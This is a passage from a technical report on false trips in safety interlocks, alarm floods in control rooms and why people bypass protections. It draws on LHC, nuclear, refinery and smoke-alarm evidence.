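In the third column, adding more similar gates cannot bring the share of dangerous events missed below 10 per cent. The fourth gate catches about one more dangerous event in 900, yet it stops almost another 2 per cent of harmless ones.

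A gate against a new hazard is different because it is the first gate for that hazard. A plant's 40 functions guard against different hazards, so the fortieth can be worth as much as the first, depending on how likely and how severe its own hazard is. If a demand is expected once in 10,000 years, even a first channel would need to prevent an accident costing 1.4 years of production to offset its false trips.

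### False beam dumps at the Large Hadron Collider

Few interlocks that require every gate to pass have had their false trips documented in print as thoroughly as the LHC's. During a fill, the period in which one load of particles circulates, the machine may keep its beams only while many separate systems all give permission. If any system withdraws permission, kicker magnets steer the beams into an absorber, an event called a beam dump. Wagner's reliability model contains almost 5,000 components, though it covers only two of the main protection systems.

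*Machine Protection System Availability (& Performance) 2010-12* (Todd, Apollonio and colleagues, 2013) covers 1,443 fills that ended after the beams had been accelerated beyond injection energy. Failures inside the protection system ended 196 of them, or 13.6 per cent. The share was between 12 and 14 per cent in each of the three years.

| Protection system | Fills ended, 2010–12 |
|---|---|
| Quench protection | 128 |
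| Beam loss monitors | 26 |
| Beam dumping system | 24 |
| Software interlock | 10 |
| Powering interlocks | 5 |
| Beam interlock system | 3 |

Quench protection, which guards the magnets against a sudden loss of superconductivity, accounts for almost two-thirds of the total. The beam interlock system, which collects all the permissions, was far more reliable than the systems that issue them, causing only three false dumps in three years.

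The total is slightly too high because it includes four dumps listed under the software interlock in 2012. Todd and colleagues note that the interlock did not fail that year, and that these dumps came from real interlock conditions.

The beam interlock system had 279 inputs, four of them from software. If the false dumps had been spread evenly over these inputs, each input would have had about a 0.05 per cent chance of falsely ending a given fill, by the formula for repeated decisions. An engineer in charge of one input would have seen it cause a false dump about once in 1,900 fills, while the whole machine lost about one fill in seven.

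In practice, some gates caused far more dumps than others. *Beam systems without failures* attributes 17 dumps to one set of faulty vacuum modules, which CERN planned to repair in the winter stop of 2011–12. When a few bad gates account for most of the dumps, repairing them helps more than small improvements everywhere. Todd and colleagues found that 12 inputs triggered more than half of the 1,090 beam dumps, intended and unintended, in 2012. But 313 of those dumps came from operators' buttons and a programmable dump command, and most of these were presumably planned.

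About half of the inputs never triggered in 2012. The conditions they guard against may never have arisen, or some of the inputs may have stopped working. Todd and colleagues could not rule out dormant failures and called for periodic tests. The dump record alone therefore cannot show whether an input that has never caused a false dump is reliable or has failed.

The LHC data also show why repair time is a poor measure of lost production. In 2012 the quench protection system had 155 faults, including 39 caused by radiation and 23 spurious signals, and the average repair took 1.1 hours. After a false dump, the operators must also inject new beams and bring them to full energy. CERN's *System's Performances in BI* (2017) compares two beam loss monitor failures that occurred within 30 hours of each other. One failed a check before it could cause a dump, and the log recorded five hours of downtime.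 The other caused a false dump, and the log recorded four minutes, although the presentation put the real loss much higher. A plant that logs only repair hours will underestimate how much production it loses to false trips.

In return, the protection worked in 2012, when each beam stored up to 146 megajoules and losing a small fraction of that energy could damage the machine. Wollmann, Schmidt and colleagues report in *Machine Protection at the LHC* that the stored beams damaged no equipment that year, apart from known problems with heating.

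They also describe a shared fault that could have defeated all of these gates. Laboratory tests showed that a fault in the 12-volt supply of the units that trigger a beam dump could have made dumping impossible. More sensor votes would not have helped, because every vote had to act through those units. CERN stopped the machine until engineers had added a circuit that monitors the supply voltage and dumps the beams if it detects a fault. This circuit is another gate that can cause false dumps.

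### Reactor scrams

The record for nuclear reactors is longer but less useful for studying false trips. A scram is the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of its control rods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tracked scrams at US reactors since 2011. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* includes both automatic and manual scrams, but it does not separate false trips from correct responses to a failed pump or a lost power line.

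NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 scrams between 2011 and 2026, of which 464 were automatic and 315 manual. The yearly total peaked at 69 in 2013. Over the whole period, the fleet of roughly 100 reactors averaged about one scram per reactor every two years. In the last five years, reactors took about 11 days on average to return to full power. At that rate, each reactor would lose at most five or six days of full output a year to scrams, or about 1.5 per cent. The actual loss is lower, because a reactor produces some power while returning to full output, and part of the time would have been spent repairing real faults anyway.

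For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor Trend* shows that the world's reactors lost between 3.2 and 5.7 per cent of their possible output to unplanned causes in each year from 2005 to 2023. The figure was 3.9 per cent in both 2005 and 2023. These figures cover every kind of unplanned loss, so they set only a loose upper limit on the output lost to false trips.

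The NRC classes a scram as an "initiating event", a disturbance from which an accident can develop. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency grades plants on unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, about a year's running. More than 3 marks a plant as an outlier and can bring closer oversight. The next two limits, 6 and 25, come from risk models and correspond to increases in the yearly chance of core damage of about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Between those limits, each extra scram a year adds roughly 1 in 200,000 to that chance.

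That is a small risk for one scram, and most scrams end without further problems. The regulator therefore separately counts "scrams with complications", in which something else goes wrong during recovery, such as a loss of main feedwater or of power to emergency equipment. More than one in a year puts a plant outside the industry's normal range.

Counting scrams can also discourage necessary ones. Some industry representatives told the NRC that including manual scrams might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original. The same concern applies to any plant that rewards its staff for a low trip count, because operators can keep the count down by not tripping the plant manually.

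### What stopping and restarting can damage

A false trip forces the plant through a sudden stop and a restart that it would otherwise have avoided. Besides lost production, Lundteigen and Rausand list stress on equipment and hazards during restoration. A furnace that trips at full load cools quickly, and its tubes, welds and flanges shrink at different rates. The restart then reverses these temperature changes. Fast-closing valves can also send pressure surges through the pipes.

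Insurance records contain some evidence that such transitions break weakened equipment. Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, reviewed 100 fires and explosions at oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, each with losses above $50 million. In 43 of them a pipe, vessel, joint or seal had failed mechanically. Eight of those 43 happened during start-up, when changing conditions exposed weaknesses unnoticed in steady running. In two others, flange bolts had worked loose after a relief valve chattered or a pipe vibrated heavily during an upset. In such cases the trip or start-up determined when the equipment failed, although it did not create the corrosion or the poor bolting.

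People also have more to do during a restart. In a safety bulletin, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2005) points out that many activities happen at once and that operators run many normally automatic systems by hand. Some interlocks, such as the heater's flame trip, cannot be fully armed yet, so the plant has fewer automatic defences while conditions are unsteady.

An interrupted start-up can leave a hazard behind. According to the CSB, workers at a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, tried to start a production unit in March 2001. Mechanical trouble downstream forced them to divert an unusually large amount of half-reacted material into a catch tank, where it decomposed, foamed and plugged the vent. Pressure built up. Twelve hours after the attempted start, when workers tried to open the tank's cover, it blew off and hot plastic killed three of them. A 2008 explosion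 at a Bayer pesticide plant also happened during a restart, after a long outage.

A stopped plant can also be unsafe to leave alone. In 2002, operators at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, shut down a distillation column with 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical still inside. Steam leaked through closed valves and kept heating the chemical, and the column exploded five weeks after the shutdown.

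One trip can cause others. When a boiler trips falsely, the units that depend on its steam may also have to shut down. The loss of steam is a real demand on their interlocks, so STR calculations don't include those trips. The plant still loses the production, and it takes longer to recover because the units must restart in order. Jarvis and Goddard list four power failures, two equipment trips, one steam failure and one loss of cooling water among the events that preceded the 100 losses.

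### How many accidents happen during start-up?

Safety literature often cites two figures on the danger of start-up, though neither is as solid as its wide use suggests. The first, from the industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), is that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. The second is that half of all incidents occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The CSB's digest on start-ups and shutdowns repeats both.

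The CCPS's source for the fivefold figure is the 1992 edition of a survey of large property losses by the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan. Krembs and Connolly (1990), in *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising*, analysed the 150 losses in an earlier edition and found that 36 (24 per cent) happened outside normal operation, including during start-ups, shutdowns, major overhauls and maintenance on running equipment. Normal operation therefore accounted for about three times as many losses as all the other modes together, which contradicts the digest's further statement that most incidents happen during start-up.

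"Five times more often" can be true only as a rate per hour, which depends on how long plants spend in each mode. The 24 per cent share gives a ratio of five if plants spend about 6 per cent of their time outside normal operation. Krembs and Connolly mention a unit that runs for three years and then stops for a few weeks. If all plants worked that way, they would spend about 2 per cent of their time outside normal operation, and the ratio would be about 16. Batch plants would lower the ratio because they start and stop constantly, and Krembs and Connolly report that most of the 36 losses came from the industries where batch work is common.

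The second figure comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article in Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers on a method of hazard review. According to the article, more than half of all incidents occur during "transient" operations, which take up less than 10 per cent of a typical plant's time. It cites accident reviews from 1998 for this. Its definition of transient includes emergencies, reactor runaways and running equipment beyond its design limits. An accident that begins with a runaway reaction therefore counts as transient, so the figure is weak evidence about start-up alone.

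Jarvis and Goddard give the best-founded figure for the share of losses that happen during start-up, because they classified each loss by what the plant was doing at the time. Nineteen of the 100 losses happened during start-up and none during a planned shutdown. If plants spent one week a year starting up, the hourly risk during start-up would be about 12 times that of the rest of the year. If they spent 16 days, it would be about five times. The review covers only very expensive fires and explosions, and Jarvis and Goddard warn against treating it as a detailed statistical analysis. Still, it supports the claim that start-up is dangerous relative to how long it lasts.

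Two other figures add less independent support than they seem to. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reports that failures of operation caused 57 per cent of large losses, and that 63 per cent of those occurred in transient conditions, but these percentages come from the same 100 losses. The CSB's count is separate, but only three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 (8 per cent) happened while continuous plants were starting up. However, those three killed 22 people, and the board had investigated further accidents during the start-up of batch processes.

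None of these sources measures the risk of restarting after a false trip. In Jarvis and Goddard's review, losses in transient operation happened most often during planned start-ups, and common failings were missing checklists, poor shift handovers and too few staff. A crew restarting after a false trip has had less time to prepare, which should make such failings more likely. But nobody has opened or replaced equipment in the meantime, so there are fewer new mistakes to discover. Comparing the risk of planned start-ups with that of restarts after false trips would require a count of each.

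Fewer false trips mean fewer dangerous restarts, but the crew also gets less practice at handling them. Clarke notes that operators on a modern plant may work for years without seeing a transient or an emergency, and recommends yearly tests on the procedures and practice on simulators.

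## How alarms overload the people who must answer them

After a trip, operators have to find the cause and keep the neighbouring units running. They get much of their information from alarms, and a single trip can set off more than a hundred. Plants also count alarms among their layers of protection.

### What it takes to answer an alarm

An operator has to notice the alarm, work out its cause, decide what to do and do it in time. HPOG's briefing note *Alarm handling* adds that the operator must know from training or instructions what to do next, and be able to tell when the situation is back to normal. Doubt about whether an alarm is real can use up the available time. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* describes the first Channel Tunnel fire, where the prescribed response began with a check that the alarm was not false. That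 check contributed to a significant delay before anyone told the train driver.

A safety analysis treats the whole chain, from the sensor through the operator to the valve, as one function with its own probability of failure on demand (PFD). *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, limits the risk reduction a plant may claim for a low-integrity safety alarm to a factor of 10, or a PFD of 0.1 at best. A plant that claims more must treat the alarm, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, objects that analyses often claim a PFD of 0.1 for the human response without any real justification.

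Even an allowed failure probability of 0.1 per demand leaves the operator little room for error. If the sensor, display and valve together fail in 2 per cent of demands, the operator must fail in no more than about 8 per cent. Two alarms that the same person must answer don't reduce risk by a factor of 100, because a distracted person can miss both.

The credit also depends on how busy the operator is. Suppose an operator misses one alarm in ten on a quiet day but half of them during an upset. If the dangerous alarm comes during an upset, as it often will, the plant gets a risk reduction of 2 instead of 10. The upset acts as a common cause because it both creates the demand and weakens the protection against it.

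### Milford Haven and the first survey

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours beforehand. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists other problems: a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

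Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes the regulator's recommendations that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can monitor and make the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. The regulator also recommends that the ultimate safety of a plant not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

*Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) reports on a survey for HSE that found similar problems elsewhere. *Synopsis* (Campbell Brown, 1997), a BP engineer's notes on the conference where they presented it, gives some details. The survey covered 14 sites, including refineries, chemical plants and power stations, as well as three engineering headquarters. Some sites averaged more than one alarm every two minutes, and operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly". Avoidable incidents may have cost as much as £1 million per site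 per year.

### How many alarms are too many?

The survey became the main basis for EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). The current edition, the fourth, is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The table gives benchmarks for one operator, as Foord and the CSB quote them from earlier editions.

| Alarms reaching one operator | EEMUA 191's assessment |
|---|---|
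| Fewer than 2 in ten minutes, as a long-term average | manageable |
| Fewer than 10 in the ten minutes after a major upset | manageable |
| 20 to 100 in ten minutes after an upset | hard to cope with |
| More than 100 in ten minutes after an upset | definitely excessive |

At the highest rate, the guide expects operators to give up on the alarm system.

The other main reference, the International Society of Automation's standard ISA 18.2, recommends that a system spend less than about 1 per cent of its time in alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. In practice, a flood usually means more than 10 alarms in ten minutes. Under a definition reproduced by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), it ends only when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. In a table, the automation supplier Emerson adds that a plant should act if it averages more than three alarms in ten minutes or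 spends more than 5 per cent of its time in flood.

Some alarms take up attention without helping anyone:

- A **standing alarm** stays active for a long time, often more than 24 hours, perhaps because the equipment is out of service.
- A **chattering alarm** switches on and off repeatedly, typically because a reading hovers around the alarm limit.
- A **nuisance alarm** is any alarm that sounds without a need for action. Siemens (2021) puts chattering alarms under this heading, along with "fleeting" ones that clear almost at once.

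A few sources often produce a large share of the alarms. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which had about 11,000 alarms, 70 points generated half of the more urgent "alert" alarms in March 1997. Lloyd's Register later analysed 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships and found too many alarms during upsets and an overwhelming number of nuisance alarms.

### Why a backlog grows

The industry's Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium estimates that people can analyse and react to at most about 10 alarms in ten minutes, or one a minute. Suppose an operator works at that rate, and that both the arrival of alarms and the time each one takes vary randomly. Queueing theory then gives the average time from an alarm to a completed response:

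average time = 1 / (handling rate − arrival rate)

| Alarms arriving in ten minutes | Average time to a completed response |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 minutes |
| 5 | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 10 minutes |
| 9.5 | 20 minutes |

Delays therefore become serious before the operator reaches the limit. Beyond it, the queue has no stable length:

backlog = (arrival rate − handling rate) × duration

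If 50 alarms arrive every ten minutes and an operator answers ten in that time, 240 are waiting after an hour. An operator who took them in order would reach the newest one four hours later. If the arrival rate fell to two every ten minutes after the first hour, clearing the backlog would take five more hours.

In practice, operators skip repeats and deal with urgent alarms first instead of working through the list in order. This works only if few alarms are urgent. EEMUA 191 recommends giving high priority to about 5 per cent of alarms, which would leave two or three needing immediate attention in a flood of 50 in ten minutes. Foord describes a Mediterranean gas platform where 3,000 of the 6,000 alarms had top priority, so the same flood could contain 25 top-priority alarms. "Cause for alarm", in *Offshore Engineer*, describes how operators in such floods acknowledge alarms without looking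 at them.

Averages hide these episodes because they don't show peaks, the trade magazine Chemical Engineering warns. Even ISA 18.2's limit on time in flood allows 7.2 hours a month, so a plant could have one seven-hour flood every month, all on one operator's shift, and still meet the target.

### How one trip sets off many alarms

When a fired heater trips, its fuel pressure drops, its flames go out and its outlet temperature falls. The units that depend on its heat begin to cool. Engineers usually set alarm limits for a running plant, so each expected change can raise an alarm. A software supplier quoted by Campbell Brown counted 176 alarms in the 45 minutes after one heater trip, an average of about 39 every ten minutes.

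Redundant channels multiply the number of alarms if each channel has its own. Sizewell B had four parallel sets of reactor protection equipment with 696 alarms between them. The station's engineers found that using one alarm per cause would reduce the total to 233.

Foord reprints a story that Bransby and Jenkinson invented to illustrate the effect, based partly on events they had observed or heard about. A scaffolder slips and closes the air supply to a valve. The valve shuts, a reactor trips, and for 20 minutes the operator receives more than 30 alarms a minute. He is busy trying to save the rest of the plant and doesn't look at the alarm list until half an hour after the trip. The list is eight pages long. He misses a high-level alarm in the middle of the fifth page, and gas escapes and ignites.

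The reactor trip in the story was real, because the level had fallen after the valve cut off the feed. But a false trip can produce just as many alarms, so a gate that trips too often also adds to the alarm load.

### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, a cloud of naphtha vapour caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Oregon, Ohio, near Toledo, killing two brothers who worked there. Naphtha is a light flammable liquid made from crude oil. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) puts the damage at about $597 million.

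The trouble had begun that morning with a leak and an emergency shutdown in another unit. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., a control desk normally staffed by one operator received 3,712 alarms, about one every 12 seconds. From 7 a.m. until the fire, only two ten-minute periods had fewer than 10 alarms. During the last two hours, each ten-minute period had between 24 and 281.

At 5:41 p.m. a control-room operator opened a valve to lower the level in an overfull drum. This sent liquid naphtha to a tower that was running on vapour only. The tower overflowed through a bypass line into the fuel gas mix drum, which normally held only gas for the furnaces and boilers. The mix drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. Its colour marked it as high priority, but 55 alarms arrived in about seven minutes. Nobody radioed the outside operators until 6:17, just after a second, high-high alarm.

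The outside operators began to drain the drum, and the two brothers released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7:04. The most frequent alarm of the final 75 minutes had signalled high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum, a clue to where the liquid was coming from. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on that alarm.

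The board identifies the release to the ground as the direct cause and the alarm flood as one of five contributing factors. It believes the flood delayed responses and led to errors, and that with fewer alarms the operators might have found the source and closed the valve. It is more certain that a high-level interlock on the tower's feed valve would have stopped the overflow without operator action. The refinery's existing safeguards were alarms, relief valves designed for overpressure, and furnace interlocks that could act only after liquid had entered the fuel gas pipes.

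A design team may have deleted an interlock like this in 2016, judging that a relief valve was enough. In November 2019, naphtha overflowed by the same route, but operators closed the valve before any reached the furnaces. The refinery added no automatic safeguard afterwards.

The missing interlock therefore matters more than the alarm flood. The flood helps explain why people failed to stop the overflow, but the refinery depended on them only because it had no interlock to close the valve. At the spurious failure rate assumed earlier for a single sensor, such an interlock would have closed the valve falsely about once in 20 years.

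The overload on the day of the fire would have looked much less severe in monthly figures. The desk averaged 254.5 alarms an hour that day and was in flood for 68.75 per cent of the 24 hours, compared with 4.85 an hour and 0.18 per cent of the time in January 2022. In a 30-day month with one such day and otherwise like January, the desk would average 13 alarms an hour and be in flood 2.5 per cent of the time. Those averages exceed the targets in Emerson's table, 12 an hour and 1 per cent, but are below the limits for action, 18 an hour and 5 per cent.

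Ohio Refining Company, which now runs the refinery, has since fitted the mix drum with an automatic drain and limited how far the feed valve can open. Its June 2023 alarm policy still measured alarm floods by their share of each month, so the CSB asked for measures of individual floods. By December 2024, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company was checking flood indicators daily as well as monthly, and its process control team was reviewing each case in which a desk exceeded a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The CSB accepted these changes and reports that an alarm review significantly improved the desk's performance, but gives no figures.

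### Reviewing, suppressing and shelving alarms

Engineers review whether each alarm should exist, a process they call rationalisation. HSE's principle is that every alarm should have a defined response and give the operator enough time to carry it out. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) estimates that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and notes that organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the plant's condition. Operators at Sizewell B resisted reductions because they were used to frequent alarms.

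Operators also disagree about which alarms are useful. Atkinson had qualified operators rate the same simulated alarms on a five-step scale from "action" to "nuisance". Agreement was 0.18 among 13 operators in one exercise and 0.20 among six in another, where 0 means no reliable agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The questionnaire may have caused some of the disagreement, but a review that relies on one person's judgement could remove an alarm that a colleague needs.

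Engineers can quieten the remaining alarms in several ways. A deadband keeps an alarm from clearing until the reading has moved well back inside its limit, which stops most chattering. A short delay filters out brief excursions. Suppression by plant state silences alarms that a shutdown has made irrelevant, such as a low-flow alarm in a stopped unit. Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a limited time.

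Campbell Brown's notes contain some of the few before-and-after figures:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression by plant state, one heater trip | 176 alarms | 14 alarms |
| Similar software, two trips at BP's Grangemouth refinery | not stated | 18% and 23.5% fewer |
| One alarm per cause, Sizewell B reactor protection | 696 alarms | 233 alarms |
| Status changes, grouping and shelving, Sizewell B | about 6,500 a day (estimate) | 730 a day |

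The heater figure comes from the software's supplier. BP tested the same supplier's product at Grangemouth and got a much smaller reduction. In a flood of 30 alarms a minute, a 20 per cent cut would still leave 24 a minute. Part of Sizewell B's daily reduction came from reclassifying alarms as "information", a category that still produced almost 6,000 messages a day.

Filtering out repeats would not have ended the Toledo flood either. In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times, and six of them accounted for 47 per cent of those soundings. The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable. But if each of the 203 alarms had sounded only once, the operators would still have received an average of about 27 every ten minutes.

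Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, favours defining alarms better at the outset over blocking them after they trigger. In the experiment behind this advice, people looked for target alarms in a stream of items that appeared every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The rate affected how well they detected the targets, but the proportion of targets, which ranged from 2 to 10 per cent, did not. Even the slowest stream had 75 items in ten minutes, so the result applies more to alarm floods than to periods with few alarms.

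Any method that hides alarms can hide a real one. At Drax power station in England, the system automatically shelved an alarm that sounded more than 10 times in five minutes. The first shelving lasted 20 minutes, and the time doubled if the alarm repeated excessively again during the next 20 minutes, up to a maximum of 640 minutes. The list still marked the alarm in a different colour, but a real problem could go unannounced for more than ten hours.

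ISA 18.2 allows designers to make some safety alarms impossible to shelve. At Toledo, operators could shelve certain alarms for up to 12 hours. While the tower was filling with naphtha, an operator shelved the tower's two high-level alarms, which then disappeared from the active alarm screens. In its hazard analysis, the refinery had counted on an operator's response to the tower's level alarms as a safeguard against this overflow.

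## Why people switch protections off

An operator at Toledo shelved two alarms on a tower while it was overfilling. People also disable trips and machine guards, sometimes permanently. Engineers use "bypass" for any action that stops a protection from working, authorised or not, though for machinery the usual word is "defeating".

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) cites a literature review that lists 72 possible incentives to bypass. Four stand out for interlocks: distrust after false trips, safeguards that block legitimate work, time pressure, and managers who tolerate bypassing. These need different remedies, because a more reliable sensor can restore trust in trips but won't help a technician who can't do the job with the guard closed.

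### How often a trip is right

Suppose a function faces one real demand in ten years and its single sensor causes 0.05 spurious trips a year. In a century it would trip about ten times for a real demand and five times for nothing, so it is right in two trips out of three. With three sensors voting 1oo3, the false trips rise to 0.15 a year, or 15 in a century, and the function is right in only two trips out of five. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value:

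predictive value = true trips / (true trips + false trips)

| Sensor voting | False trips per year | Share of trips that are right, one demand in 10 years | Share of trips that are right, one demand in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2oo3 | 0.0026 | 97% | 79% |
| 1oo1 | 0.05 | 67% | 17% |
| 1oo2 | 0.10 | 50% | 9% |
| 1oo3 | 0.15 | 40% | 6% |

The sensors are the same in the last two columns, and only the demands are rarer. A plant that improves its process control has fewer real upsets, so its interlocks look less trustworthy. False trips caused by valves lower the figures further. If the function with one sensor also had valves that caused 0.17 false trips a year, as in Rausand and Lundteigen's example, about three in ten of its trips would be genuine.

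If trips occur independently, operators who work with the single-sensor function for ten years have a 14 per cent chance of seeing at least one false trip and no true one. For the 1oo3 function the chance is 29 per cent. It rises to 70 per cent if demands on the 1oo3 function come only once in 100 years, and most crews would then know the function only as a nuisance. Even a true trip may not impress them, because it ends in an ordinary shutdown and nobody sees the explosion it prevented.

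A low predictive value is still a poor reason to bypass a function. Whether a gate is worth keeping depends on the same comparison of losses as whether it is worth adding. With one demand in ten years and 0.15 false trips a year, three out of five trips are false. If each false trip loses 24 hours, the function still prevents more downtime than it causes, provided an accident would stop the plant for more than 36 hours.

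### Experiments on crying wolf

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to warnings that have often been false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces most false alarms to a fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarm limits very low to miss as few dangers as possible.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms. The other 10 per cent answered all alarms or none.

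Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true works badly when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of all alarms, they make the right choice 62.5 per cent of the time and miss three-quarters of the real dangers. If they ignored every alarm, they would be right 75 per cent of the time but miss all of the real dangers.

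Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by solving sums while an alarm system checked the quality of containers of the finished product. The system caught 80 per cent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed and varied only the share of containers that were bad. One alarm in ten was true when about 5 per cent of containers were bad, and nine in ten were true when about 82 per cent were bad.

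In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of trials, those for whom 10 per cent of alarms were true answered only about 16 per cent of them, while those for whom 70 or 90 per cent were true answered almost all. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically every one.

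The scoring partly explains this. Missing a bad container lost the same two points as intervening needlessly, so ignoring alarms that were usually false earned the most points. In a plant, a missed demand can do far more harm than a needless response. If it does 100 times as much harm, responding is the better choice when more than about 1 per cent of alarms are true.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Of the 32 students for whom 10 or 30 per cent of alarms were true, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block. Most kept checking, even when nine checks in ten showed that the alarm was false. In a third experiment a check took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 participants ignored more than 80 per cent of the alarms.

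Checking alarms took time from other work. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check them completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 for students who could not. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added another task, and the extra workload affected how people responded to the alarms.

Results also differ on how many false alarms it takes to produce the effect. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and others in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true, and clearly slowed down only when 25 per cent were true. In a driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both highly reliable and less reliable warnings. The same article cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates.

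### Smoke alarms without batteries

The laboratory participants could ignore their alarms but not switch them off. Household smoke alarms offer more direct evidence about disabling, because anyone can remove the battery. Cooking sets off ionisation alarms more often than photoelectric alarms, which detect smoke with light, because ionisation alarms respond more readily to the fine particles from a hot pan. Researchers can therefore assign the two types at random and check later which alarms still work.

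*Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (Mueller, Sidman and colleagues, 2008) compared ionisation and photoelectric smoke alarms in 761 households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20 per cent of the ionisation alarms no longer worked, compared with 5 per cent of the photoelectric ones. The most common reason for both types was a disconnected or missing battery.

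Yang, Jones and colleagues, in *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, followed 628 homes in rural Iowa for 42 months. They found a smaller difference:

| Alarm nearest the kitchen | Owner reported a nuisance alarm in the past year | Still working at 42 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ionisation | 25.6% | 80.0% |
| Photoelectric | 13.3% | 86.4% |

Alarms with a reported nuisance alarm had about half the odds of still working. If an alarm without one has an 85 per cent chance of working after 42 months, halving the odds lowers the chance to about 74 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between alarm types, because the researchers assigned the types at random but could not assign the nuisance alarms. Alarms with long-life lithium batteries were 7.9 percentage points more likely to work than those with ordinary batteries, so some of the missing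 batteries had probably gone flat before they were removed.

Together, the trials are good evidence that false alarms lead some people to disable a protection. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* describes the same pattern in a community programme in Cape Town, where nuisance alarms increased over time and many households took their alarms down. Bypassing is harder in a plant, where an operator may need a key, a password or a colleague's signature. But a false trip in a plant is also much more disruptive than a few minutes of noise in a kitchen.

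### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Field evidence from air traffic control, however, suggests that false alerts did not make controllers distrust true ones. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are on course to come closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five US facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. They concluded that "Cry-wolf appeared to be absent", because controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not miss more true alerts, answer them later or lose separation between aircraft more often.

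*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67 per cent of the time. They made no response to 62 per cent of the conflict alerts at en-route centres and 44 per cent at terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. None of these unanswered alerts led to an operational error, and many of the alerts gave controllers no new information, so a count of unanswered alerts alone might exaggerate the cry-wolf effect.

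The experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest why controllers respond to alerts differently from students who can't check them. A controller watches the same aircraft on radar and can verify an alert at once, whereas someone with only a warning light must judge it by its past record. Controllers are also trained professionals responsible for real aircraft, while the students stood to lose a few points.

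But the field result compares false-alert rates at only five facilities, which differ in many ways besides their alerts. The two studies may also share data, since both include five en-route facilities and Wickens commented on the earlier analysis. Good average performance also doesn't rule out a few serious lapses. The Federal Aviation Administration had asked for the 2007 study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues classed 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts as nuisances, a broader category than false alerts, and warned that so many could desensitise controllers.

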